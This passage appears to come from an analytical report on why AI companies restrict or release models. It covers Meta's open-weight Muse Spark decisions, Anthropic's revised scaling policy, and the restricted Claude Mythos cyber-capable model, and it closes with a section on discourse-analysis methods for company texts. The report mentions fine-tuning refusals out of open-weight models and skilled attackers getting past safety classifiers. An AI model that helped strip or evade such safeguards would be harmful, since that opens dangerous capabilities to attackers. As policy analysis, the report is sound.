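A harder problem is that users can train the refusals away. Meta's announcement points developers to tools for further training, which honest users want but attackers can also use. In 2025, OpenAI tried to make its own open model dangerous before releasing it, but Meta's announcement mentions no such test. Meta's high rating in April applied to a model without safeguards, so a moderate rating for version 1.2 in October would reflect the same standard only if Meta tested the model with its refusals removed. Testing only its willingness to refuse would be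 an easier standard.

**Comparable models.** In April, Meta's testers also examined what attackers could already download. They asked Muse Spark and three unnamed open models questions about the hardest steps in carrying out an attack. Higher scores mean more dangerous ability.

| Subject of the test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
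| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

One downloadable model already matched Muse Spark on operations and scored slightly higher on biology, the danger Wang later cited. Meta could have used this comparison to justify opening Muse Spark's weights, but it kept them closed. That is evidence that its caution in April was sincere, or at least that Meta was not then looking for a reason to release them.

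By October, stronger open models were available. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models from the summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in general performance, which is only a rough guide to biological ability. Muse Spark Open probably added less to what attackers could already do than the first model would have in April. Under Meta's framework, however, this should not have been enough to lower the rating, which is based on whether a model would substantially contribute to an attack, compared with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Only the highest rating, "critical", takes into account whether the model would "uniquely" enable the attack. Staff do test comparable models from other companies, which may still have influenced their judgement.

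The **business case** changed the most visibly. In April, Muse Spark was the first product of an expensive reorganisation and Meta's best model. By mid-October Meta had two newer generations, so publishing version 1.2 gave competitors little they could use against its leading product. Meta also filled a brief gap in strong Western open models. Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that rank above the best Western one. Reflection and the French company Mistral announced strong models that week, but Meta published its weights first.

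The licence for Muse Spark Open shows how far Meta's interests had moved since Llama 2. By Lambert's account, a company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta. Other developers use such terms to claim a share of what hosting companies earn from their models. The licence gives Meta a way to make money from an open model, although Zuckerberg had presented this in 2024 as no part of the company's plan.

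The record fits the explanation that Meta wanted from April onwards to release a Muse model with open weights, mainly for commercial and political reasons, but delayed the release and changed its form because of a biological finding. Reframing alone explains less, because it doesn't account for why Meta reported a high risk in April or gave up a point of performance for safety training. Meta may simply have learned that the risk was acceptable, but that explanation depends on a test of the stripped model that Meta's announcement does not describe.

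### Had Meta always decided case by case?

Meta's best defence is that its policy never changed. On this account, it always decided model by model, opening what was safe and keeping its most capable systems closed, and it applied the same policy to Muse Spark, Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder.

The first part of this defence is sound. In April 2024, three months before his letter, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, prohibited releasing a model rated high risk until staff had reduced the danger. In April 2026, Meta said that its new standards applied to open, API and closed releases. Keeping a model closed because of biological tests was the kind of decision Zuckerberg had described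 two years earlier.

The 2024 letter is harder to reconcile with it. It described safety testing before release but named no danger that would make Meta keep a model closed. Readers took the letter as a general commitment. When Muse Spark launched, the blog Intelligibberish quoted its claim that open-source AI was "the world's best shot" at opportunity and security for everyone. The letter left out a reservation its author had voiced in spring 2024.

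The letter contradicts the second part of the defence. In it, Zuckerberg wrote that he expected Llama to become the most advanced family of models in the industry from 2025, and he promised to give it away. Meta published its most capable model the same day. Keeping the best model closed was therefore a new policy. The timing suggests the reason was commercial, because Zuckerberg first said publicly that he was worried about helping competitors in July 2025, and Meta opened its API to developers a year later.

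Meta may not have settled on the policy until the autumn of 2026. When it promised in August to open Muse Spark 1.2, that model was the most advanced it had on the market. If Meta had published the weights that week, it would have given away its best system, as it did in 2024. It published them in October, after releasing version 1.3 and Muse Wonder, and only then did Wang say that Meta usually keeps its strongest models closed. The extra safety training may explain the delay, or Meta may have waited until it had a better model to sell.

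## Anthropic's reasons for restricting dual-use capabilities, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic makes money by selling access to its Claude models, so it loses sales when it restricts them and regains sales when it loosens the restrictions. The company has also had to explain why people who feared advanced AI were building it.

### Why a worried company builds frontier models

Some of Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained why they kept building frontier models, the most capable of their time. It argued that dangerous behaviour might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some methods of controlling models worked only on large ones. If large models proved very dangerous, researchers would also need such models to show it. Anthropic acknowledged that this work could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology,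 but thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying out-of-date systems.

Anthropic had already held back one model, the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of selling. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. During the delay, a competitor released ChatGPT and created the market. Anthropic's willingness to let that happen is fairly good evidence that it meant what it said about not speeding up progress. But other companies' releases ended the delay, and Anthropic cited no discovery about Claude itself.

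Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the US Senate the same reason for building frontier models, in nearly the same words. Mills would have expected a company to vary its reasons with its audience, but Anthropic did not do so here. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, that he found no discussion of anyone's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to go faster.

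### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched dangerous capabilities with safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

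Anthropic wrote that its promise to pause would give it an incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would let it resume. If other companies adopted similar policies, they might compete to be safer, which Anthropic called a "race to the top".

The policy explicitly rejected an argument that Anthropic would later adopt. It measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI. Anthropic wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

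In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The text still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so a reader could easily miss how conditional the promise had become.

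The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the stricter third level. Anthropic's evaluators had found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic released the model with added classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

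### Dropping the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed it to pausing alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which a sacrifice helps only if enough others make it too. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it would take regardless of what other developers did from its recommendations for the whole industry. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors had strong safeguards that it had not yet matched.

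This argument applies Anthropic's founding reason from 2023 to the promise it made that year to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic wanted to stay at the frontier because safety research required it, and a long pause would have made it fall behind. The reason and the promise were in tension from the start, but this mattered little until the next level of safeguards began to look impractical.

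Some of the change was in the evidence. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. This shows that danger is hard to measure, but it is not by itself a reason for a weaker promise. In 2025 Anthropic faced the same uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The next safeguards would cost far more, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

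Anthropic also wrote that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that federal action on safety had been slow. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the Responsible Scaling Policy, denied that these political changes had prompted it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the lack of regulation was not new, and that he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws. Anthropic told Business Insider, as quoted by Firstpost, that the reasons were "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. These accounts can all be true, but they differ on which cause came first.

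Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it warned of, in which careful developers lose ground to careless ones because they paused, "has not yet arisen". Its own position had meanwhile improved. The critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the promise was in place when Anthropic was worth $183 billion and gone by the time it was worth $380 billion, but acknowledges that a timeline cannot show what anyone intended.

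Karnofsky's post contains better evidence about incentives. He wrote that if Anthropic had declared a model to be over one of the next thresholds, the old policy would have forced a slowdown that "could be extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of those thresholds. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but such pressure makes motivated belief more likely. His remedy was to remove the penalty so that staff could report a danger without shutting down the business, but a report of danger now has fewer consequences.

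### What the critics thought Anthropic had promised

Many critics accepted the new policy's reasoning but objected to the broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding on the company. He thought Anthropic should be held accountable for giving that impression.

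Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the revision he said he had meant only that the text stated them clearly, and had never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the terms at will. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, though he had seen few specific examples of people making important plans because of it.

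In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the 2026 policy allowed Anthropic to cross a threshold before its competitors. The 2024 exception had only let it follow a reckless competitor across, on the ground that another dangerous model would add little risk. Mowshowitz still preferred that Anthropic weaken its commitment openly rather than quietly, as did Williams and Freund, who had never expected Anthropic to pause. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new risk reports that came with Anthropic's change.

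Anthropic therefore made the revision only partly because of what it had learned. It had found that its thresholds were hard to apply and that other developers and governments would not soon join it, but nobody at Anthropic claimed to have learned that advanced models were less dangerous than the company had thought in 2023. The revision also spared the company a burden that was about to become large, and Karnofsky was unusually open about that.

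### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of its next model internally on the day the new policy took effect, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card (a developer's description of a model and its test results). Karnofsky had started working on the policy much earlier, so the model cannot have inspired the revision, though it may have affected the timing.

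Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that the developers had since repaired:

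- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem;
- a chain of flaws in Linux, the system that runs most servers, that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

Anthropic's security researchers wrote in a technical post that developers had yet to repair more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack.

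In *Claude Mythos* (thezvi), Mowshowitz argued that the danger from Mythos was more concrete than the one OpenAI had cited for GPT-2. He wrote that OpenAI had acted on general caution, while Mythos would have given attackers usable weapons against nearly all software. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

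Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, about five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Amazon began offering restricted access through its cloud service on the same day, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) shows.

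Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to deploy models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had already foreseen giving vetted users access to a dangerous capability that also had beneficial uses.

No threshold in the February policy required any of this, since the thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Williams and Freund had noticed that the new version removed the old one's references to cyber operations without explaining why. Decoupling usually means that a company is less careful than its published policy, but here Anthropic was more careful. That supports the view that its concern about hacking was sincere, but also suggests that its framework was a poor guide to which risks would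 change its decisions.

### Other explanations for the restriction

Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos to everyone. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a post on a personal blog, argued that the company was already struggling to serve Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had tightened customers' quotas at busy times and was signing deals with Google for more chips. Giving a few partners access to a model takes far less capacity than offering it to millions of people.

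Publicity is another possible motive, since a model too dangerous to sell makes the company that built it look impressive. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the system card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling commercially.

Anthropic could also have been courting large customers and the US government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners in Glasswing and sold access to Mythos through their cloud services. Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials, and it argued that such capabilities were a reason for the United States and its allies to keep their lead in AI. Its recent public confrontation with the Department of War gave it some reason to show that it could be useful to the government.

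All these explanations fit the events of April. They differ in what they predict about a later public release.

| Main reason for withholding Mythos | When a public version should appear | Who should then get the hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of cyberattacks | When safeguards are ready | Vetted defenders only |
| Scarce computing capacity | When the model is cheaper to run or capacity has grown | Anyone who can pay |
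| Publicity | While interest is high | Most customers, with safeguards mainly for show |
| Favour with large customers and government | After favoured organisations have had a head start | Those organisations, whether or not they need it for defence |

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, about two months after the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Anthropic had launched two versions of one underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but the system passed requests about certain subjects in hacking, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that could not do the dangerous work. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies could use it.

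A shortage of computing capacity could well have contributed to Anthropic's caution in April. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview, according to *Behold Mythos!*, and such a large cut suggests that serving the model had become easier. But a shortage cannot explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted, because the company was already serving the same underlying model to the public, and answering a question about hacking takes no more capacity than answering one about tax law.

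The publicity explanation fits the evidence less well. Repairs by outside developers show that at least some of the flaws were real. Anthropic had also published cryptographic hashes of many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about a document but lets its owner prove later that the document existed. If Anthropic had been bluffing, publishing the hashes would have made the bluff easier to expose. The safeguards could also inconvenience honest customers by diverting some legitimate scientific and security work. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic benefited from the attention and could charge twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, but an honest warning would have benefited it too.

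It is harder to judge whether Anthropic was seeking favour. Apple, Google and Microsoft are rich customers, but they also write the operating systems and browsers that Mythos had broken into, so any serious effort to repair that software would have started with them. Who was given access later is better evidence. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an expansion of Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In October Anthropic let qualifying security professionals apply for three levels of access. By version 5.2 the price of Mythos had fallen to $8 and $40. If Anthropic had wanted to reserve an advantage for its largest customers, it gave up much of that advantage within months.

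One of Fable's safeguards suggests a commercial motive. It diverted some requests connected with distillation, the method Meta had used to make Muse Glimmer. Distillation could spread dangerous abilities to models without safeguards, but it also lets competitors copy an expensive product cheaply. Anthropic would have wanted to prevent that copying even if Mythos had been harmless.

### When the government cut off access

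After the June launch, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was unavailable. It apologised to customers for the disruption and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. According to a later announcement, export controls on the model had been lifted and Anthropic had restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

This is an unusually clear case of outside pressure, because access to the model changed although Anthropic gave no sign that it had changed its mind about the danger. Anthropic wrote about the loss of access as a supplier would write about a failed service, though someone who saw only that a powerful hacking tool had disappeared might have thought the company had become more cautious. The first customers to regain access were American, while Glasswing had grown to cover organisations in more than fifteen countries. An organisation's nationality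 matters to a government that controls exports, but it is little guide to whether the organisation can be trusted to repair software.

The interruption also makes it harder to argue that Anthropic restricted Mythos to please the government, since officials took over the decision anyway. The restriction may even have helped them, because a company that has called its own product a threat to national security can hardly object when the government treats it as one. Anthropic may not have foreseen this in April, but the episode gives every developer a reason to describe its next model in milder terms.

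### A solved problem or an overstated one?

According to Axios's summary, Anthropic judged in April that no existing safeguards were sufficient. If that was true, two months was a short time to build new ones. This could mean that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, or that it lowered its standards when it wanted to sell the model.

Anthropic's actual statement in April was narrower. The company ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview and said it would release other models of the same class only with safeguards. It also promised a programme, which now exists, for security professionals to apply for exemptions. The June release was therefore consistent with the plan, although Anthropic had given no date and few readers would have expected it so soon.

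The safeguards were also easier to build than the word "solved" suggests. Fable 5 passed many questions that both attackers and defenders ask to a weaker model, whoever was asking. Anthropic therefore did not need to teach the model to tell the two apart, which is very difficult when their questions are the same. Anthropic had also been running classifiers for biological weapons since 2025, so two months is a plausible time for extending a method it already used.

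How often a skilled attacker can get past the classifiers matters most. Penn said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 internally and brought in outsiders to attack it, but Anthropic also warned that its precautions were imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report* had already found that sophisticated attackers could often defeat models' safeguards. Anyone who defeated Fable's would reach the same underlying model that Anthropic reserved for vetted users. In recent tests, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on the core of Windows using an already public flaw.

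Anthropic's later figures show how much capability the safeguards take from honest users more clearly than how much they deny attackers. In one test of scientific research, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. For hacking, it reports results for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. By the time of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic was restricting the use of an ability that its ordinary models also had. With its safeguards removed, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known software flaws, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to vetted organisations.

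The danger in April was probably real, and the June remedy only partly addressed it. Developers had also had two months to fix the worst flaws, and competitors had been catching up, which reduced the value of further delay, as it had with GPT-2. Anthropic had predicted in April that other AI developers would soon have similar capabilities. These circumstances could justify a release even if the original risk assessment was right. Release would also have been the most profitable choice, and Anthropic decided for itself which tests were good enough.

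### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported the main charge, that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

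The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings but disagree about which should change, so the number of signers is weak evidence for any particular view of the risk.

Anthropic had anticipated the main criticism in 2023, when it argued that only a company at the frontier could study the worst dangers and prove that they existed. That argument was easier to accept when it came with a promise to stop. The 2026 policy still provides for delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has one. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

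## Coding and counting company texts

Discourse analysis is the systematic study of how people use language in social life. Researchers decide which documents to read and what to look for, then apply the same rules to every document. This makes it harder to trace a company's reasons by picking only the well-known statements that suit a favourite theory.

### From documents to findings

Researchers begin by choosing a corpus, the set of documents they will analyse, and this choice can determine much of the result. For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how the makers of popular chatbots describe safety. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "responsibility", and took the top 25 results for each company. Their sample of 75 documents therefore depended partly on a search engine's ranking. For *Competing visions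 of ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) instead collected every article they could find in the news and research sections of OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025, 424 in all. They added 30 publications that OpenAI had written or co-written.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, listed 19 people who direct how companies fund and build AI, and analysed two texts by each of seven of them. He accepted only written pieces of at least 750 words. This excluded Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who had published none. Mark Zuckerberg was among the 19 but not the seven, so the corpus contains none of his arguments for open weights.

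The next step is to write a codebook, a list of labels ("codes") with rules for attaching them to passages. In De and colleagues' study, the first author drafted codes such as "developer responsibility" from a random sample of documents and revised them with the second author. Both coded five more documents per company separately, then refined the codebook and repeated the exercise. The first author coded the whole corpus with the final version.

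Separate coding shows whether two people who follow the same rules reach the same answers. The percentage of passages on which they agree can overstate their consistency when a code is rare. Suppose two coders each attach a code to 10 of 100 passages, but only five of those passages are the same. They agree on 90 passages, including 85 that both left unmarked. If each had marked 10 passages at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement: (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.44, which is mediocre. Fiss and Zajac reported an agreement figure for their German annual reports, while De and colleagues described their rounds of comparison without giving one.

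Computers can search far more text than people can code. Wilfley and colleagues listed 75 concepts and counted how often each appeared, treating "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one. They also looked for themes they had not chosen beforehand. One program turned common two- and three-word phrases into lists of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar numbers. Another found dense groups of phrases, which the researchers then read and named, so even the automated part ended with human judgement.

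### How writers justify a decision

Critical discourse analysis examines how language supports or challenges power. The British linguist Norman Fairclough divides the work into three stages, which can be applied to OpenAI's 2020 statement that an API was "inherently safer" than an open-source release. At the description stage, an analyst would notice that "inherently" makes the advantage sound like a fact about the technology. At the interpretation stage, the analyst would ask how OpenAI came to write the statement and how customers and critics would understand it. At the explanation stage, the analyst would connect the statement to wider circumstances, such as OpenAI's need for revenue.

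Analysts consider incentives only at the explanation stage, where the text provides the least evidence. Pérez-Urbina lists three long-standing criticisms of the method: analysts may read their own politics into a text, their procedures can be loose, and they often lack evidence for their claims about society. An analyst who already believes that companies talk about safety to make money can find that motive in almost any sentence.

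A narrower tool comes from the linguist Theo van Leeuwen (2007), in *Legitimation in discourse and communication*. He studied texts about a child's first day at school, from picture books to teachers' manuals. He set aside every phrase that described what people did, and looked in the remainder for answers to the question "why should we do this?" The answers fell into four groups:

- Authority: an expert, a person in charge, a rule, a tradition or the majority supports the act.
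- Moral evaluation: the act is good. Writers often convey this with one adjective, such as "natural", or by comparing the act with something readers already approve of.
- Rationalization: the act serves a purpose, or fits the way the world works.
- Narrative: in a story, people who act rightly do well, or people who act wrongly come to grief.

Van Leeuwen also found, as Mills would have expected, that writers often gave the same activity different purposes for different readers. In a children's book, a girl runs to the slide for fun, while in a teachers' text she uses apparatus "to promote muscular coordination". He warns that no linguistic test can identify moral evaluation, so analysts have to recognise it from their knowledge of the culture.

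The categories can help researchers study organisations that seldom let outsiders in, such as AI companies. *We pursue justice* applied them to the websites of 41 philanthropic foundations and recommended the approach for "hard-to-research actors".

### OpenAI's account for the US government

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, was collecting views on powerful models with widely available weights. In its submission, OpenAI recounted the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and set out what it wanted from policy. The table applies van Leeuwen's categories to six passages from the submission.

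| Category | What OpenAI wrote | How the passage justifies OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | It was among the first developers to face the question of how to release such models | Experience makes it an expert |
| Authority | Its Preparedness Framework forbids deploying a "high" risk model unless safeguards reduce the risk | A rule governs its decisions |
| Moral evaluation | Warning others before a wide release resembles "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a flaw secret until someone can repair it | Readers already approve of the comparable practice |
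| Rationalization | Selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts" | Revenue serves a good purpose |
| Narrative | It released GPT-2 in stages, saw no significant misuse and then published the full model | Caution led to a happy ending |
| Narrative | With Microsoft, it disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if they had had the weights | Openness would have led to harm |

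In the first story, a careful developer can eventually publish its model's weights, while in the second, publishing them would have been a mistake. OpenAI concluded that open weights and paid access are both useful tools. With both stories on record, it could justify either choice for its next model. In August 2025, it released one model with open weights and another through paid access within two days.

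Coding each passage by whose motive it describes shows that OpenAI, in Mills's terms, imputed commercial motives to others and avowed better ones for itself. OpenAI wrote that many companies had opened their weights for reasons including "brand, recruiting, and attracting a developer ecosystem". For its own earlier open models, it mentioned benefits to researchers and users. It admitted that it sold access to GPT-3 partly for money, but tied the money to research and safety. The contrast may be self-serving, but OpenAI was at least partly right about its rivals, as Zuckerberg's letter about Llama showed four months later.

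A coder who marked every passage about danger would also find some that are in tension. OpenAI used the hackers to show why a developer needs to keep control of a model. Later in the submission, it wrote that losing control had "limited consequences" for the time being, because even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". It also cited its own study finding that GPT-4 added no significant risk of biological attack. These statements are compatible if the hackers gained little from the models, but they mean that OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's weights private without claiming that publishing them would be especially dangerous.

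The codes classify the GPT-2 passage as a story, but checking its accuracy requires the documents from 2019. Compared with those documents, the 2024 version presents the staged release as the original choice and leaves out the copies that others had made. Its only example of possible misuse is phishing emails, which came last on the 2019 list, after fake news. OpenAI may have chosen that example to suit its readers, or because it was the shortest.

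The codes also cannot show what OpenAI believed. OpenAI asked the government for a "voluntary innovation-friendly" approach and argued that developers of cheaper models should not have to test for catastrophic risks. A company that sincerely thought current models fairly safe would be about as likely to say this as one that wanted to avoid regulation, so the statements are little evidence for either explanation. The coding itself is open to dispute. OpenAI called responsible disclosure a "norm", so another coder could reasonably file that passage under the authority of custom.

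### What a rising count can mean

Only 16 of the 424 web articles that Wilfley and colleagues collected (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used the word most announced a new compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber had included it. Mentions of "safe" and its variants rose from 27 in 2020 to 687 in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety as it became more commercial. They call the result ethics washing, or using ethical language to protect a reputation without letting it constrain conduct.

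Raw counts rise whenever a company publishes more, and Wilfley and colleagues don't give the yearly word totals needed to correct for this. They do give yearly counts for nine related terms, including "risk", "policy" and "alignment". The table shows these counts, with each term's share of the nine-term total in brackets as a crude correction.

| Term | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
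| "Safe" and variants | 121 (63%) | 27 (49%) | 64 (33%) | 687 (51%) |
| "Risk" | 19 (10%) | 9 (16%) | 45 (23%) | 386 (28%) |
| "Ethics" and variants | 2 (1%) | 1 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| All nine terms | 192 | 55 | 195 | 1,357 |

Between 2020 and 2024, the count for "safe" and the total for all nine terms both grew about 25-fold, so the word's share barely changed, while the share for "risk" rose every year from 2019 to mid-2025. The increase could be because OpenAI learned its models were becoming more dangerous, because it adopted a framework with "risk" ratings in 2023, or because it was imitating regulators. Since all nine terms come from the same area, the shares would not show whether OpenAI had started to write more about safety, risk and policy together and less about everything else.

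Words also change meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, more than in any other year, but it mostly referred to the rule by which a trained program chooses its actions. By 2023 and 2024, phrases such as "usage policy" had become common. Some mentions of "safety" in 2019 come from Safety Gym, a research tool OpenAI published that year.

The phrase analysis is more informative than the counts. OpenAI's early phrases, such as "concrete safety problem", belong to research. Its later phrases, including "safety bounty" and "safety incident" between 2020 and 2022 and "safety security committee" in 2023 and 2024, refer to something closer to company procedure. A company can therefore keep giving "safety" as its reason while changing what it means by the word.

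OpenAI decides which texts stay on its website and how to label them, so the site is not a neutral record. For example, OpenAI first filed its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment" and later under "Safety" alone. Wilfley and colleagues found this change by checking old copies in the Internet Archive, but they spot-checked the site rather than reconstructing it year by year. A count based on the current labels would reflect how OpenAI classifies its old texts now, not how it did when it published them.

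OpenAI's research publications used "ethics" or a related word more often, in 31 of 180 cases (17.2%). The researchers suggest that academic readers expect such language. Length probably explains part of the difference, because a long paper is more likely than a short web article to contain any given word. Some of the vocabulary may also have come from outside partners, who co-wrote two of the three publications that used the word most. The 30 publications in the main corpus cannot show how common the word is, because the researchers selected them for containing it.

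The charge of ethics washing needs evidence about conduct, which word counts cannot provide. It also does not fit the main finding well, since a company that used ethics as a cover would presumably mention ethics more often. Wilfley and colleagues could reply that "safety" now serves as the cover, and that may be so, but a company that cared about safety would use the word too.

### When the codebook contains the theory

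De and colleagues found that companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and society, and rarely say who should answer for harm that has already occurred. Google advised governments to be cautious about making AI developers legally liable. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". Both positions could save the companies money. Anthropic also argued, as a sincere campaigner for safety might, that burdensome rules could discredit the rules needed to prevent a catastrophe.

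Some of the study's themes were almost certain to appear because the researchers searched for documents containing words such as "responsibility", "accountability" and "mitigation". They then found that companies write a great deal about responsibility and mitigation. The companies' vagueness about accountability is more informative, because the search did not guarantee it. But the researchers also began from a definition of safety that includes accountability, inclusion and equal access. Someone who defined safety as the absence of accidents might have found the same documents fairly complete. De and colleagues acknowledge that their reading is interpretive and call for studies that follow companies over time. They analysed the 75 documents as one body of text, so their study cannot show that any company's reasons changed.

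Similarities between companies are also hard to interpret, because imitation, shared interest and shared belief could all produce similar texts. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compared texts that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published within weeks of each other. It found that both texts acknowledged risk without letting it affect the argument, and both implied that the leader's own company was central to the future. The paper attributes these similarities to the companies' shared position, but allows that competitors may also gain by promoting a common story.

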